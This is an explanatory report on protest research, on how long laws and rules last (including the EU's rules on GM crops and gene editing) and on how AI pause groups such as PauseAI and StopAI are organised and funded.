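| Sunrise Movement | A Green New Deal | National staff with autonomous hubs | A place in shaping Biden's platform, then the narrower Inflation Reduction Act | Credits for batteries, nuclear and geothermal power; most consumer credits gone; wind and solar credits closing |

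## Does disruptive protest help or harm the wider cause?

The Extinction Rebellion members who disrupted the Tube in 2019 belonged to what sociologists call a radical flank, the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest. A staff-led group can dismiss an employee who blocks a train, or announce that they acted alone. Nobody in a leaderless movement has the authority to do either, so the other participants have to deal with the consequences.

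The movement against frontier AI already has a radical flank. StopAI activists blockaded the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and in 2026 a court sentenced one of the organisers, a 69-year-old retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, to jail. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) describes her as the first person to be sentenced to jail for protesting against AI.

Experiments suggest that disruptive protest usually reduces support for the protesters. Results differ on whether it also harms their cause, and several experiments found that separate, more moderate groups gained support.

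### The activist's dilemma

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which reports six experiments with 3,399 people in total, according to Psyciencia. Participants learned about protests that varied in how extreme they were, then rated their support for the movement. Extreme protests were those that people saw as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion.

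In six experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, participants gave less support to movements that used more extreme tactics, and in five of the six they also became less supportive of the cause. They tended to see the tactics as immoral, which weakened their emotional connection to the movement and made them identify with it less. Feinberg's team calls this a dilemma because other research finds that the same tactics can attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

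James Ozden, a protest researcher, objects that the experiments gave every protest the same audience, when in practice far more people hear about soup thrown at a Van Gogh than about an orderly march (*Feinberg et al., 2020*). If a march wins over one viewer in 100 and a blockade only one in 500, the blockade still gains twice as many supporters when ten times as many people see it. But if seeing a blockade lowers support compared with seeing no protest, a bigger audience makes the damage worse.

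Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a British trial that made roughly the comparison Ozden's argument needs. The trial compared 2,573 people who had just read one of 100 real news articles about disruptive environmental protests with 649 who had not. Among those who had not read an article, 13% named the environment as one of the country's top problems, and the share was 13 points higher among readers. Readers' average support for three environmental policies was also 3 points higher, from a base of 47%, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists was 5 points lower, from 54%. Concern about climate change and intentions to act did not measurably differ between the groups.

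Vandeweerdt leans towards thinking the protests help overall, because policy support probably matters more than whether people call themselves environmentalists. In a straw poll of twelve colleagues, six leaned the same way, one disagreed and five were undecided. The trial tested the effect of single articles, so it cannot show how reading about such protests every week affects people.

Surveys that ask people whether disruption puts them off may exaggerate the harm. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of respondents said disruptive tactics reduced their support for efforts to address climate change, and 13% said the tactics increased it. Yet in an experiment, reminding people of the protests did not change their beliefs about climate change. Some respondents may have been expressing dislike of the protesters. Similarly, in two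 studies by Nylund and colleagues, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, extreme tactics turned participants against the activists but not against the climate movement or climate action, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

### When moderate groups gain

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the effect a radical group has on its moderate allies. He studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). Moderate organisations received more money from white donors when more radical black organisations were active. The pattern fits the idea that radicals make moderates look reasonable, but donors may also have been responding to the same events that produced the radicals.

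Experiments can separate these explanations. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a group whose demands and tactics were either moderate or radical, then all read the same description of a second, moderate group. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

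Among people who had read about radical tactics, support for the moderate climate group averaged 73.2 out of 100, compared with 69.3 among those who had read about moderate tactics. Their willingness to act on the group's behalf was also about four points higher. Both effects are small, roughly a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Neither experiment found a change in support for the wider cause or its policies.

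Radical demands had almost no effect on support for the moderate group, so the contrast seems to come from tactics. On this evidence, a group that marches peacefully for an immediate ban would not make its more cautious allies look much better. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a contrast because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. They also warn that the benefit could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the groups are the same.

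Markus Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab, which researches protest, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 British adults just before Just Stop Oil's week of motorway blockades in November 2022, and 1,415 of the same people afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth. The estimated link between increased awareness and support for climate policies was slightly negative, but too weak to distinguish from chance.

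This was a survey, not an experiment, and the COP27 climate summit began during the same fortnight. Someone who followed the news closely would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change. Social Change Lab replies that news about the summit should have produced a link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for climate policies, and there was none. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because news about climate campaigners could improve people's view of a familiar charity without changing their view of policy. The survey also asked about both groups together, which may have increased the contrast between them.

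Other experiments have produced mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found that a radical flank increased support for moderates in a British study of 485 people. In an American study of 455, it instead reduced support for the radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no benefit for a moderate group. Participants in that study became less supportive of the activists and of climate policies, and less willing to join the movement.

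Moderates may win more public support if they openly criticise radicals. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that support for moderate climate activists improved when they actively distanced themselves from radical ones. A leaderless movement, however, has nobody who can criticise radicals on its behalf.

### Violence, votes and rainfall

Votes are a harder test than survey answers, which commit people to nothing. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s. Places near peaceful protests moved towards the Democrats compared with similar places elsewhere. To estimate the effect of violent protests, Wasow used rainfall, as the Tea Party study did. The violence reduced the Democratic share of the white vote by about 5.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.7 to 10.4.

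In *Do Protests Work?*, Dickens (2025) finds Wasow's rainfall method more convincing than the comparison of matched counties. Peaceful protests may have been more common in places that were already becoming more Democratic, and matching similar counties cannot rule this out. Dickens accepts the rainfall method as evidence of cause and effect, provided that it passes a "placebo test". If rain matters because it keeps protesters at home, rain on days without protests should not predict how people vote.

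The Tea Party study largely passed when its researchers tried 627 other dates. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests did not pass, because rain in six of nine comparison periods also appeared to predict changes in the vote, including rain a month before the protests began. Its researchers suggest that this is partly because wet weeks tend to follow one another. Dickens is unconvinced and leaves those protests out of the main calculation.

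Dickens estimates from studies of the Tea Party, the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day in 1970 that peaceful protest increased the relevant share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points. The Earth Day figure measures attitudes as a proxy for votes. If each study were matched by an unpublished one that found no effect, the estimate would fall to 0.8 points. Dickens is 90% confident that protests work in some contexts, and discloses donating to PauseAI US in 2024 and wanting to find that protests work.

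All three were large, peaceful protests across the United States, so the strongest causal evidence does not cover actions such as a few people sitting on a motorway gantry. That evidence is contested even for ordinary protest. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* examined 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, comparing opinion before and after each wave and between places with more and less protest. According to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, it found "precise null effects" on opinion and voting for every wave except Black Lives Matter, which Dickens excluded.

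Comparing places with more and less protest requires assuming that they would otherwise have followed the same trend, an assumption rainfall studies don't need. But studying every major wave of protest avoids the risk that researchers mainly study, or publish on, the famous protests that seemed to work.

### Where the studies agree

Some of the disagreement disappears when the outcomes are separated. A dash means that the result concerns something else.

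| Study | Attention | The disruptive group | A moderate group | The cause or its policies | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Fixed by the design | Less support | – | Less support in five of six experiments | – |
| Simpson and colleagues | Fixed by the design | Less support | More support | No change | – |
| Social Change Lab, motorway surveys | More awareness of Just Stop Oil | – | More support | No clear link to the protests | – |
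| Vandeweerdt | More people named the environment as a top problem | – | – | Slightly more support | – |
| Wasow, violent protests | – | – | – | – | Fewer white votes for Democrats |

Feinberg and Willer worked on both of the first two papers, whose main findings are compatible. Disruption hurts the group that does it, but a separate group can benefit. Whether the wider cause suffers is still unsettled, and differences in study design do not fully explain the conflicting results.

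Wasow's finding is mainly about violence. Lunch-counter sit-ins were disruptive but peaceful, so the losses Wasow attributes to violence do not imply that a peaceful roadblock would also lose votes. Social Change Lab's *Do disruptive protests work?* describes polling from Britain, Sweden and Germany in which disruptive climate protests could shift voting intentions towards parties with stronger climate policies. The stone-throwers in Simpson and colleagues' experiment did help a moderate group, but participants were rating a group they had just read about, whereas voters in 1968 were choosing a president after real riots.

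The benefit to moderates also depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth had its own name, staff and spokespeople, so people could like it while disliking Just Stop Oil. In a leaderless movement, marchers and people who block roads often use the same name, so the public may blame them all, with no separate moderate group to gain from the contrast.

### No experiment on AI protest

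No published experiment appears to have tested how disruptive protest affects support for AI safety groups or AI laws. The nearest work, Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposes a trial of messages about AI rather than protest tactics.

The climate results may not carry over to AI safety. About 92% of respondents had heard of Just Stop Oil after the motorway protests. Social Change Lab thinks the flank effect may work best in large movements whose factions are easy to distinguish. People who have never heard of any AI safety group may assume the first one they see on the news represents the whole movement.

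Some AI protests also differ from anything in these studies. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. A hunger strike is drastic, but it puts the protester at risk rather than other people and need not block anyone's way, so experiments on blocked roads and broken windows give little idea of how the public will react.

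### Why a shift in opinion is not a law

Even the favourable results show only short-term effects on opinion, and a bill can take years to pass. Vandeweerdt measured opinions after people had read one article, and Social Change Lab finished its second survey ten days after the blockades. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* refers to evidence that the initial backlash against disruptive animal rights protests did not last, and gains in support could fade just as quickly.

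For a shift in public opinion to affect policy, legislators also have to care about it, and many people who support a policy do not vote on that basis, as the nuclear freeze campaign found. A three-point rise in support can matter if it decides close seats or reassures a minister who already wants to act. It matters much less if the governing party opposes the policy and its voters have not changed their views. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* finds that the evidence for protest's effects on policy is more mixed than the evidence for its effects on opinion or votes, and attributes this to differences in political structures and existing public opinion.

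One of the policies in Vandeweerdt's trial was the plan to end sales of new petrol and diesel vehicles in Britain by 2035. The Conservatives dropped their support for the plan in the week the results came out. Vandeweerdt expects that the protests made this decision slightly more damaging politically for the party, but they did not prevent it.

Average support can also hide a threat to a law's survival. The motorway surveys found faint signs that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil made people who were already cool towards environmental groups less supportive of climate policies and made sympathisers more supportive. If disruption does divide people this way, average support could stay the same while an opposition party gains more voters who would welcome repeal.

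## Why do some rules outlast the movements that demanded them?

Research on American law suggests that how long a rule lasts depends a lot on who comes to rely on it and who governs next. Some rules pass easily but are gone within a year or two, while others last for decades although few voters know they exist. Europe's restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops, the case that AI campaigners have studied most closely, have survived in weakened form for more than 25 years.

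### Reforms that change who has a stake

The political scientist Eric Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that passing a reform is only the start of the struggle over it. He followed American reforms in six areas, including taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and pollution, to see which ones lasted. Kelman (2008) points out in *How to sustain reforms* that these were reforms on behalf of the general public that lacked the support of powerful interest groups. Everyone gains a little from such a reform, but a few organisations lose a lot, and they still have lobbyists after the newspapers stop covering it.

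Patashnik argues that lasting reforms destroy the "policy subsystem", the established group of officials, legislators and lobbyists who ran the policy. Airline deregulation did this. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress then phased out those powers and closed the board at the start of 1985. By then airlines had spent heavily on new hubs, new carriers had entered the market, and passengers had got used to cheaper tickets. An airline that wanted its old protection back would have had to persuade Congress to create a new agency, over the objections of rivals who had done well without one.

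The tax reform of 1986, by contrast, eroded. Congress removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but the committees that wrote tax law and the lobbyists who visited them stayed in place, and new breaks soon followed.

Timing also makes reforms harder to sustain. Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's programme to improve government, observes in *Reinventing Reform* that a reform upsets existing arrangements at once, while its benefits often arrive after the leaders who passed it have left office.

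Six cases cannot establish a general law, and the theory risks being circular. It explains nothing if the only evidence that a reform reshaped its politics is that the reform lasted. The theory is more useful as a prompt to ask, before a rule passes, who would lose money if a later government removed it.

### One group, two programmes

Once in force, a rule creates supporters or opponents who affect whether it survives. Political scientists call this policy feedback, and two American programmes for older people show it working in opposite directions.

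Social Security, the public pension that Congress created in 1935, is the standard example of a self-reinforcing policy. Retirees depend on the payments, vote in large numbers and have organisations that watch every proposed change. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed letting workers put part of their contributions into private accounts. His party controlled both houses of Congress, yet neither house voted on the plan.

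The design of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 created the opposition that led to its repeal. The Act limited what older people had to pay towards hospital and doctors' bills, and was due to add cover for prescription drugs. Congress charged the cost to older people, with the better-off paying up to $800 extra in 1989. Many older people already had similar insurance from a former employer, and the charges began before some of the main benefits. In August 1989 angry pensioners in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House committee responsible for taxes. Congress repealed nearly all of the Act before the end of the year, although Econlib's *the 1989 repeal of an entitlement* notes that such benefit programmes are among the hardest to repeal.

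So the same group of voters protected one programme and destroyed the other. The programmes differed in who paid for them and whether those people paid before they saw any benefit.

A rule that restrains companies can build support even though it sends nobody a monthly payment. A company that has paid to comply may not want a cheaper rival to be excused. But this works only if companies expect the rule to last. According to the research grant database Grantome's summary of work by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, people who expect a law to be repealed or revised will not invest in complying with it. A rule that looks temporary may therefore never gain the supporters who could have made it permanent.

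### How long laws and programmes survive

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied how often federal programmes end, using data on all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially, and a 1% chance of ending. Over a decade, that means 34 to 40% of programmes ended or changed substantially, including about 10% that ended. According to an interview published by the Niskanen Center, about 15% ended within 20 years.

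Programmes were at greater risk when control of Congress changed parties, especially when the new members' views were far from those of the Congress that had created the programme. When the previous majority lost an average of 10% of its seats, spending on programmes fell by about 4%.

Programmes became much less likely to be ended after about ten years. Berry and Howell think this is partly because interest groups and officials have had time to organise to protect them, which is Patashnik's mechanism. But the same pattern would appear if some programmes were weaker from the start. Suppose half of all programmes face a constant 8% risk of being ended each year and the other half a constant 1%. The average risk starts at 4.5%. After 20 years most of the weak programmes have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is 2.3%, though no individual programme has become safer. So a campaign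 whose rule has lasted ten years can't assume that the rule is now secure.

The agencies that enforce rules can also be closed. David Lewis, a political scientist, argues that scholars have overlooked many cases in which an agency was closed because the party or ideology of Congress and the White House changed. Congress usually gives the closed agency's work to another body, as it did when it replaced the Interstate Commerce Commission with a new board inside the Department of Transportation.

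*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008), a study of significant federal laws, found that Congress was more likely to amend a law if different parties had shared power when it passed, or if the House and Senate had been far apart ideologically. Strong, unified coalitions could write the law they wanted and protect it from later change. Campaigners often assume nearly the reverse, that a law with support from both parties is the safest kind. Court rulings, later political conditions and features of the law itself also affected how likely Congress was to amend it.

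An amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so this is not quite a measure of survival. *The roots of legislative durability*, a doctoral dissertation that traced all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012, offers more support for compromise. The provisions that lasted longest had usually gone through lengthy deliberation, often in several committees, and had not come to a vote in the last moments of a session. Both findings can be true, because a united majority can also deliberate at length. They suggest that a movement should be wary of a clause that a friendly legislator adds to an unrelated bill at the last minute.

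Congress has been most likely to repeal major laws outright when a united party took control after a long spell in the minority. Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead found this pattern in a list they compiled of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, which Ragusa describes in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015). In their model, one standard deviation more party unity raised the probability of repeal by 208% in 1995, when Republicans had just ended such a spell. Unity made no difference for a party that had already held both chambers for ten years. Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, which fits what happened to the Inflation Reduction Act's credits.

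All of this evidence concerns the US Congress, and many of the programmes in Berry, Burden and Howell's data paid out money. None of these studies tested whether a protest movement had asked for the law or was still active afterwards. Europe's GM rules are more informative on those questions.

### How Europe restricted GM crops

From 1990 a European directive required approval before anyone could sell or grow a GM crop, but few Europeans had heard of the technology. Three events helped to change that. In March 1996 British ministers announced a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human brain disease. That autumn the first cargoes of American GM soya reached European ports. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. People had learned to distrust official assurances about food, although none of these events showed that GM food was harmful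 and most scientists consider the approved crops as safe to eat as ordinary ones. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

In January 1997 the European Commission approved an insect-resistant maize for planting, although most member states had opposed it. Austria banned the maize within weeks, and Luxembourg soon followed. Both used a clause in the 1990 directive that let a country provisionally restrict an approved product if it had reason to suspect a risk. Other countries later banned other crops. The Commission considered the bans unjustified, but when it asked ministers to lift them in 2005, a large majority refused.

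Friends of the Earth and other groups meanwhile pressured supermarkets with leaflets at the doors and stories in the press. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own products. By the spring of 1999, the largest British chains and several food manufacturers had followed. Supermarkets could change suppliers without a parliamentary vote, and once they had found non-GM suppliers, they had less reason to want the rules relaxed.

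In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to prevent a decision. Under the directive, the Commission could still have approved a crop when ministers failed to decide, as it had with the maize, but it chose not to. The moratorium lasted without a law to establish it because the officials who could have ended it preferred to wait.

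The unwritten halt was also easy to challenge. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that both the moratorium and the national bans broke trade rules. By then the Commission had resumed approving GM products, starting with a type of sweetcorn in May 2004.

The written laws fared better. A directive of March 2001 required a fuller assessment of environmental risks, monitoring after a crop went on sale, and renewal of each approval within ten years. Regulations on labelling and tracing followed in 2003. In March 2015 another directive let member states ban the cultivation of GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. By that October, 17 countries and parts of two others had used it to stop GM maize being grown.

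The restrictions then changed the industry, much as Patashnik describes. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to the United States. The next year Monsanto said it would withdraw most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe. By 2018 European farmers, nearly all of them in Spain, were growing about 120,000 hectares of GM maize, while American farmers had about 75 million hectares of GM crops. Because so few people in Europe grew GM crops, there were few with a reason to fight for repeal.

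### The exception for gene editing

Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 directive covered plants made this way. Breeders and farm organisations spent the following years seeking an exemption.

They got much of it on 17 June 2026, when the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388 (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). The regulation divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials have checked that they qualify. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the GM rules and still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides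 are excluded from the first category (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Those were the main traits of the GM crops that people protested against in the 1990s. The regulation will apply two years after it enters into force.

A coalition of 30 agricultural and food organisations welcomed the approval of the EU's regulation on new genomic techniques (NGTs), which followed more than eight years of negotiation (ISAAA, *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation*, 2026). Opponents said in a statement that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders" (EUbusiness, *New GMOs*, 2026).

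The 2001 directive is still in force, but its critics have moved a growing class of products outside its scope. The same can happen to any law that defines what it covers by a technical method, including AI laws that rely on the amount of computation used in training.

### What an AI campaigner made of the case

Soon after the first protests over catastrophic risks from AI in 2023, a researcher who had taken part in several of them studied the GM case for lessons. The researcher read about GM crops for 70 to 80 hours and surveyed six expert historians, but spent only about ten more hours researching protest in general, and was less confident about the conclusions for AI.

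The study's conclusions were mixed. The European GM campaign had beaten a rich industry without, as far as the author could find, any demonstration of tens of thousands of people, which suggested that small protests could matter. But GM campaigners had allies in government who wanted a halt, and the author knew of no governing party that wanted to pause AI. The study judged this difference more important than all the reasons for optimism and expected a pause to be hard to win in the short run.

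Official records correct some of the study's history. The study dates the moratorium from 1999 to 2002, but the WTO panel found that it was still in effect in August 2003, and the gap between full approvals ran from October 1998 to May 2004. The study also says many countries banned approved crops in 1997, but the panel's record shows that only Austria and Luxembourg did so that year. The halt was therefore somewhat longer and the first wave of bans much smaller than the study says, but this does not affect the argument about allies.

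The choice of case is a bigger limitation. The study examines a campaign that had succeeded, but American activists opposed the same crops from the same companies with very little effect. Events such as mad cow disease may also have contributed to the outcome that the study partly attributes to protest.

### Professional campaigners and crop-pullers

Two kinds of campaigner opposed GM crops. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had staff who lobbied ministers, briefed journalists and negotiated with retailers. Looser networks took direct action in the fields. In Britain from 1998, a campaign called GenetiX Snowball asked small groups to pull up a few GM plants openly and accept the legal consequences. Others worked at night. In one count of 50 direct actions against British trials, 33 were covert. The *Faucheurs volontaires*, or volunteer reapers, began in France in 2003.

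Crop-pulling suits a leaderless network well. Field trials are outdoors, the British government published their locations, and a handful of people could ruin one without anyone's permission. Crop-pulling also made research more expensive. Security for one later British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

The moratorium began in the middle of this decline, and a company has little reason to test a crop that it cannot get approved, whether or not anyone pulls it up. The crop-pullers may have sped up the decline and kept the subject in the news, but they did not write the rules or cast the votes that halted approvals. In June 1999 the environment ministers of France and Italy both came from Green parties, and their two countries held 20 of the 26 votes needed to block a decision.

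Some formally organized groups also took direct action. Greenpeace's British director, Peter Melchett, helped cut down a GM trial crop in Norfolk in 1999, and a jury later acquitted him and 27 others of criminal damage. The Confédération Paysanne, a French farmers' union whose members destroyed GM plants, was also the lead claimant in the case that brought gene editing under the 2001 directive. It could do both because it had members willing to risk arrest and officers who could instruct a lawyer.

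### A checklist for any rule

| Item | What to ask | An example | Can a leaderless movement supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Is it a statute, an order or an unwritten practice? | The GM moratorium ended within about five years; the directives remain | No; it needs legislators, or voters in a binding referendum |
| Enforcing body | Who investigates breaches, and could a new government close the office? | Congress replaced the Interstate Commerce Commission but kept much of its work going | No |
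| Funding | Who pays, and do they pay before they benefit? | The 1988 Medicare law charged older people first | No |
| Beneficiaries | Who would lose money or security after repeal? | Supermarkets that had found non-GM suppliers | Partly; it can recruit them but not create their interest |
| Ease of repeal | What must happen for the rule to end? | California's reactor moratorium stays until the federal government approves a way to dispose of the waste | No, though it can make repeal unpopular |
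| A group that watches | Who reads the amendments and goes to court? | Members of Occupy were still defending the Volcker Rule in 2018 | Yes, if a small group keeps at it |

A rule can last without having every advantage. The California moratorium has few obvious beneficiaries, but it is written to stay in force if legislators do nothing, which is easy for them. A pause on frontier AI that continued until regulators certified safety conditions would have the same advantage. If the pause instead expired after six months unless Congress renewed it, its supporters would have to win again at each renewal.

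For the first three items, a leaderless movement depends on people inside government, whom it can press but who must draft the clause that sets up and funds the agency. Partners matter almost as much for beneficiaries. Supermarkets responded to leaflets because they feared losing customers, and the movement did not have to sign anything. A trade union or insurer considering a long campaign will probably want to know whom it is dealing with.

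Monitoring the rules is the only job a few volunteers can do without a mandate from the rest of the movement. The gene-editing exemption was harder to follow than an outright repeal would have been, because it went through court rulings, a Commission proposal and years of talks over which plants belonged in which category. Volunteers can read the legal documents, as Occupy's bank specialists did, but going to court also takes money and someone with standing to sue.

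## How are the AI pause and safety groups organised?

The best-known groups campaigning for a pause or stricter control of AI all have leaders. PauseAI has a chief executive, the more radical Stop AI had an elected leader by late 2025, and ControlAI is a staff-led lobbying group. But no person or body has authority over all of them, so nobody can promise a government that the protests will stop if it passes a particular law. Together, the groups resemble the many-centred networks that Gerlach and Hine described, although individually they have more in common with Sunrise than with Occupy.

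### From a chat server to a federation

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and put his job on hold to run it. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Members talked on Discord, an online chat service, and held weekly group calls. Volunteers, most of whom had never organised anything before, then started groups in their own countries, often by handing out leaflets or contacting politicians.

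PauseAI was a decentralised volunteer network, but it had recognised leaders and a coordinating centre. In 2024, it described itself as consisting almost entirely of volunteers, who worked in teams that each had a leader and regular meetings. Meindertsma led the fundraising team. Elsewhere, PauseAI described an international legal entity that ran the website and social media accounts, and national groups that set strategy in their own countries.

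A leadership group of around twenty people set the direction at that centre, but different members attended each meeting, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Decisions could therefore depend on who attended. Some local groups ended when one or two main volunteers became busy or moved away. Because Fournes runs PauseAI and the essay is an appeal for money, he and da Rui have reason to present the later changes favourably, but they are frank about the earlier disorganisation.

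The changes began in December 2025, when Maxime Fournes became chief executive. He had worked in deep learning for about ten years and then spent two as an unpaid PauseAI organiser. A small paid team replaced the circle of twenty and now reports to a board chaired by Meindertsma. Decisions moved from Discord to a shared database, and anything not written down does not count.

Senior volunteers and chapter leaders can still give their views through an advisory council, but they have no vote. This kind of arrangement frustrated some of Sunrise's hubs.

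### The brand licence

In a charter dated 26 March, PauseAI's international body, PauseAI Global (2026), describes the new structure as a federation whose local groups and chapters share a mission, values and a message but mostly run their own work. A new local group needs approval from its country's chapter leader or the international organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. Sunrise and Extinction Rebellion required no such approval. A chapter is a more established group that has shown it can run sustained campaigns, and it gets more support in return for more responsibility.

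Once approved, a PauseAI chapter decides almost everything for itself. The French chapter, for example, asked candidates in municipal elections to sign AI safety pledges, without waiting for an international campaign. But chapters may not contradict the shared documents, which include PauseAI's public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. The central organisation can revoke a chapter's licence to use the name. It has also been trying to take ownership of the chapters' web domains and social media accounts so that it could withdraw those.

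PauseAI handles press requests through a similar hierarchy. A local group passes regional media enquiries to its national chapter, and national or otherwise important requests go to the international communications director. This addresses Freeman's problem of the unelected media "star" because members know who is supposed to speak, although journalists can still quote whomever they like.

PauseAI's leaders defend these controls as a way to grow quickly without losing the message. They think a movement run entirely from the top would lack grassroots legitimacy and cost too much, while one run entirely from below would be incoherent and easy to capture. They particularly fear that a violent faction will attach itself to the group. Da Rui and Fournes list this among the possible failures and say it is reversible only if the organisation acts fast.

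### Drift and capture

The fear of drift has some basis. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the essay, estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI. In response, the director's chapter focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists. A critic quoted in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, an online discussion, objects that many members try to unite all opponents of AI work, whatever their reasons. The critic also thinks PauseAI copies climate campaigns without the scientific consensus that supported them.

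Other critics worry less about the members than about who will use the political support they create. If a campaign persuaded governments to restrict AI research, the largest companies might set up a body to decide which research is safe and get it written into the new rules. They might then use it to stop their competitors while continuing their own work, with the public wrongly believing it had won a pause.

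PauseAI organises around one precise demand, an international treaty, and trains members to recognise false substitutes for it. Its licence would help if a chapter began campaigning for something else, but it would not stop a company or politician from adopting the language of a pause and then writing an exemption into the law. Central control also creates a risk, because anyone who took over the central organisation could use the licence against chapters that objected.

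### Funding before and after October 2026

PauseAI operated on less than $600,000 in its first three years, an average of under $200,000 a year for work in more than 15 countries. Its leaders estimated that they needed $300,000 a year just to keep the executive team going. With about $1 million a year, they would hire more regional organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser. In mid-2026 they warned that their money would run out in October.

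The federation also expects chapters to become separate legal entities and raise their own money. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, put the chapter's costs at about £100,000 a year. The international body had paid all of this until then but could continue only until the end of June 2026, and the chapter had secured no money beyond that date.

This policy works against the controls in the charter. A chapter that depends on the centre for salaries has a strong reason to follow the centre's rules, but one with its own donors risks losing only the name and shared tools if it breaks them. PauseAI France has gone furthest towards independence, with more than 100 paying members and staff on its own payroll.

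PauseAI US, a separate organisation, has had similar trouble. In 2024 it told donors that it was fully funded only until the end of the year, after receiving nothing in the main round of a large AI safety fund. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising post, complains about how much time it took to answer demanding questions in a donation contest run by effective altruists, who try to direct money where it does the most good. The campaign ranked well but won no prize money, though some readers donated separately.

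Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, published on 29 October, describes a volunteer campaigning with PauseAI who had put her astrophysics degree on hold to work on AI safety. This is evidence that the group's volunteers stayed active, but not that its paid team survived intact. A month later, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, still considered grassroots groups very underfunded and thought more money would be useful within weeks. Gates also argued that a lack of resources can make an organisation too cautious to act when it has an opportunity. Gates founded one of these groups, and most of the entries in the roundup came from the groups themselves, so it is partly the groups' own case for more money.

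### Two organisations with one name

Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare campaigner, founded and runs PauseAI US. The group had its own leadership and donors well before the 2026 charter. By mid-2026 PauseAI was telling potential funders that PauseAI US was a separate organisation with a different approach, and later that year it publicly disowned the US group's leadership.

The disagreement was over how to treat people who work for AI companies. PauseAI accepts criticism of harmful actions but rejects attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It hopes researchers and others in the field will come to support a pause, and wants to make it easy for them to change their minds.

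Elmore thinks it is wrong to work for the AI companies or defend them, and that the people who do so will be unhappy however politely she says it. She sees the situation as an emergency in which mild criticism is too easy to ignore, and thinks open confrontation can bring in recruits and donations. She has also invoked the Nuremberg trials when writing about how AI developers might one day answer for endangering humanity.

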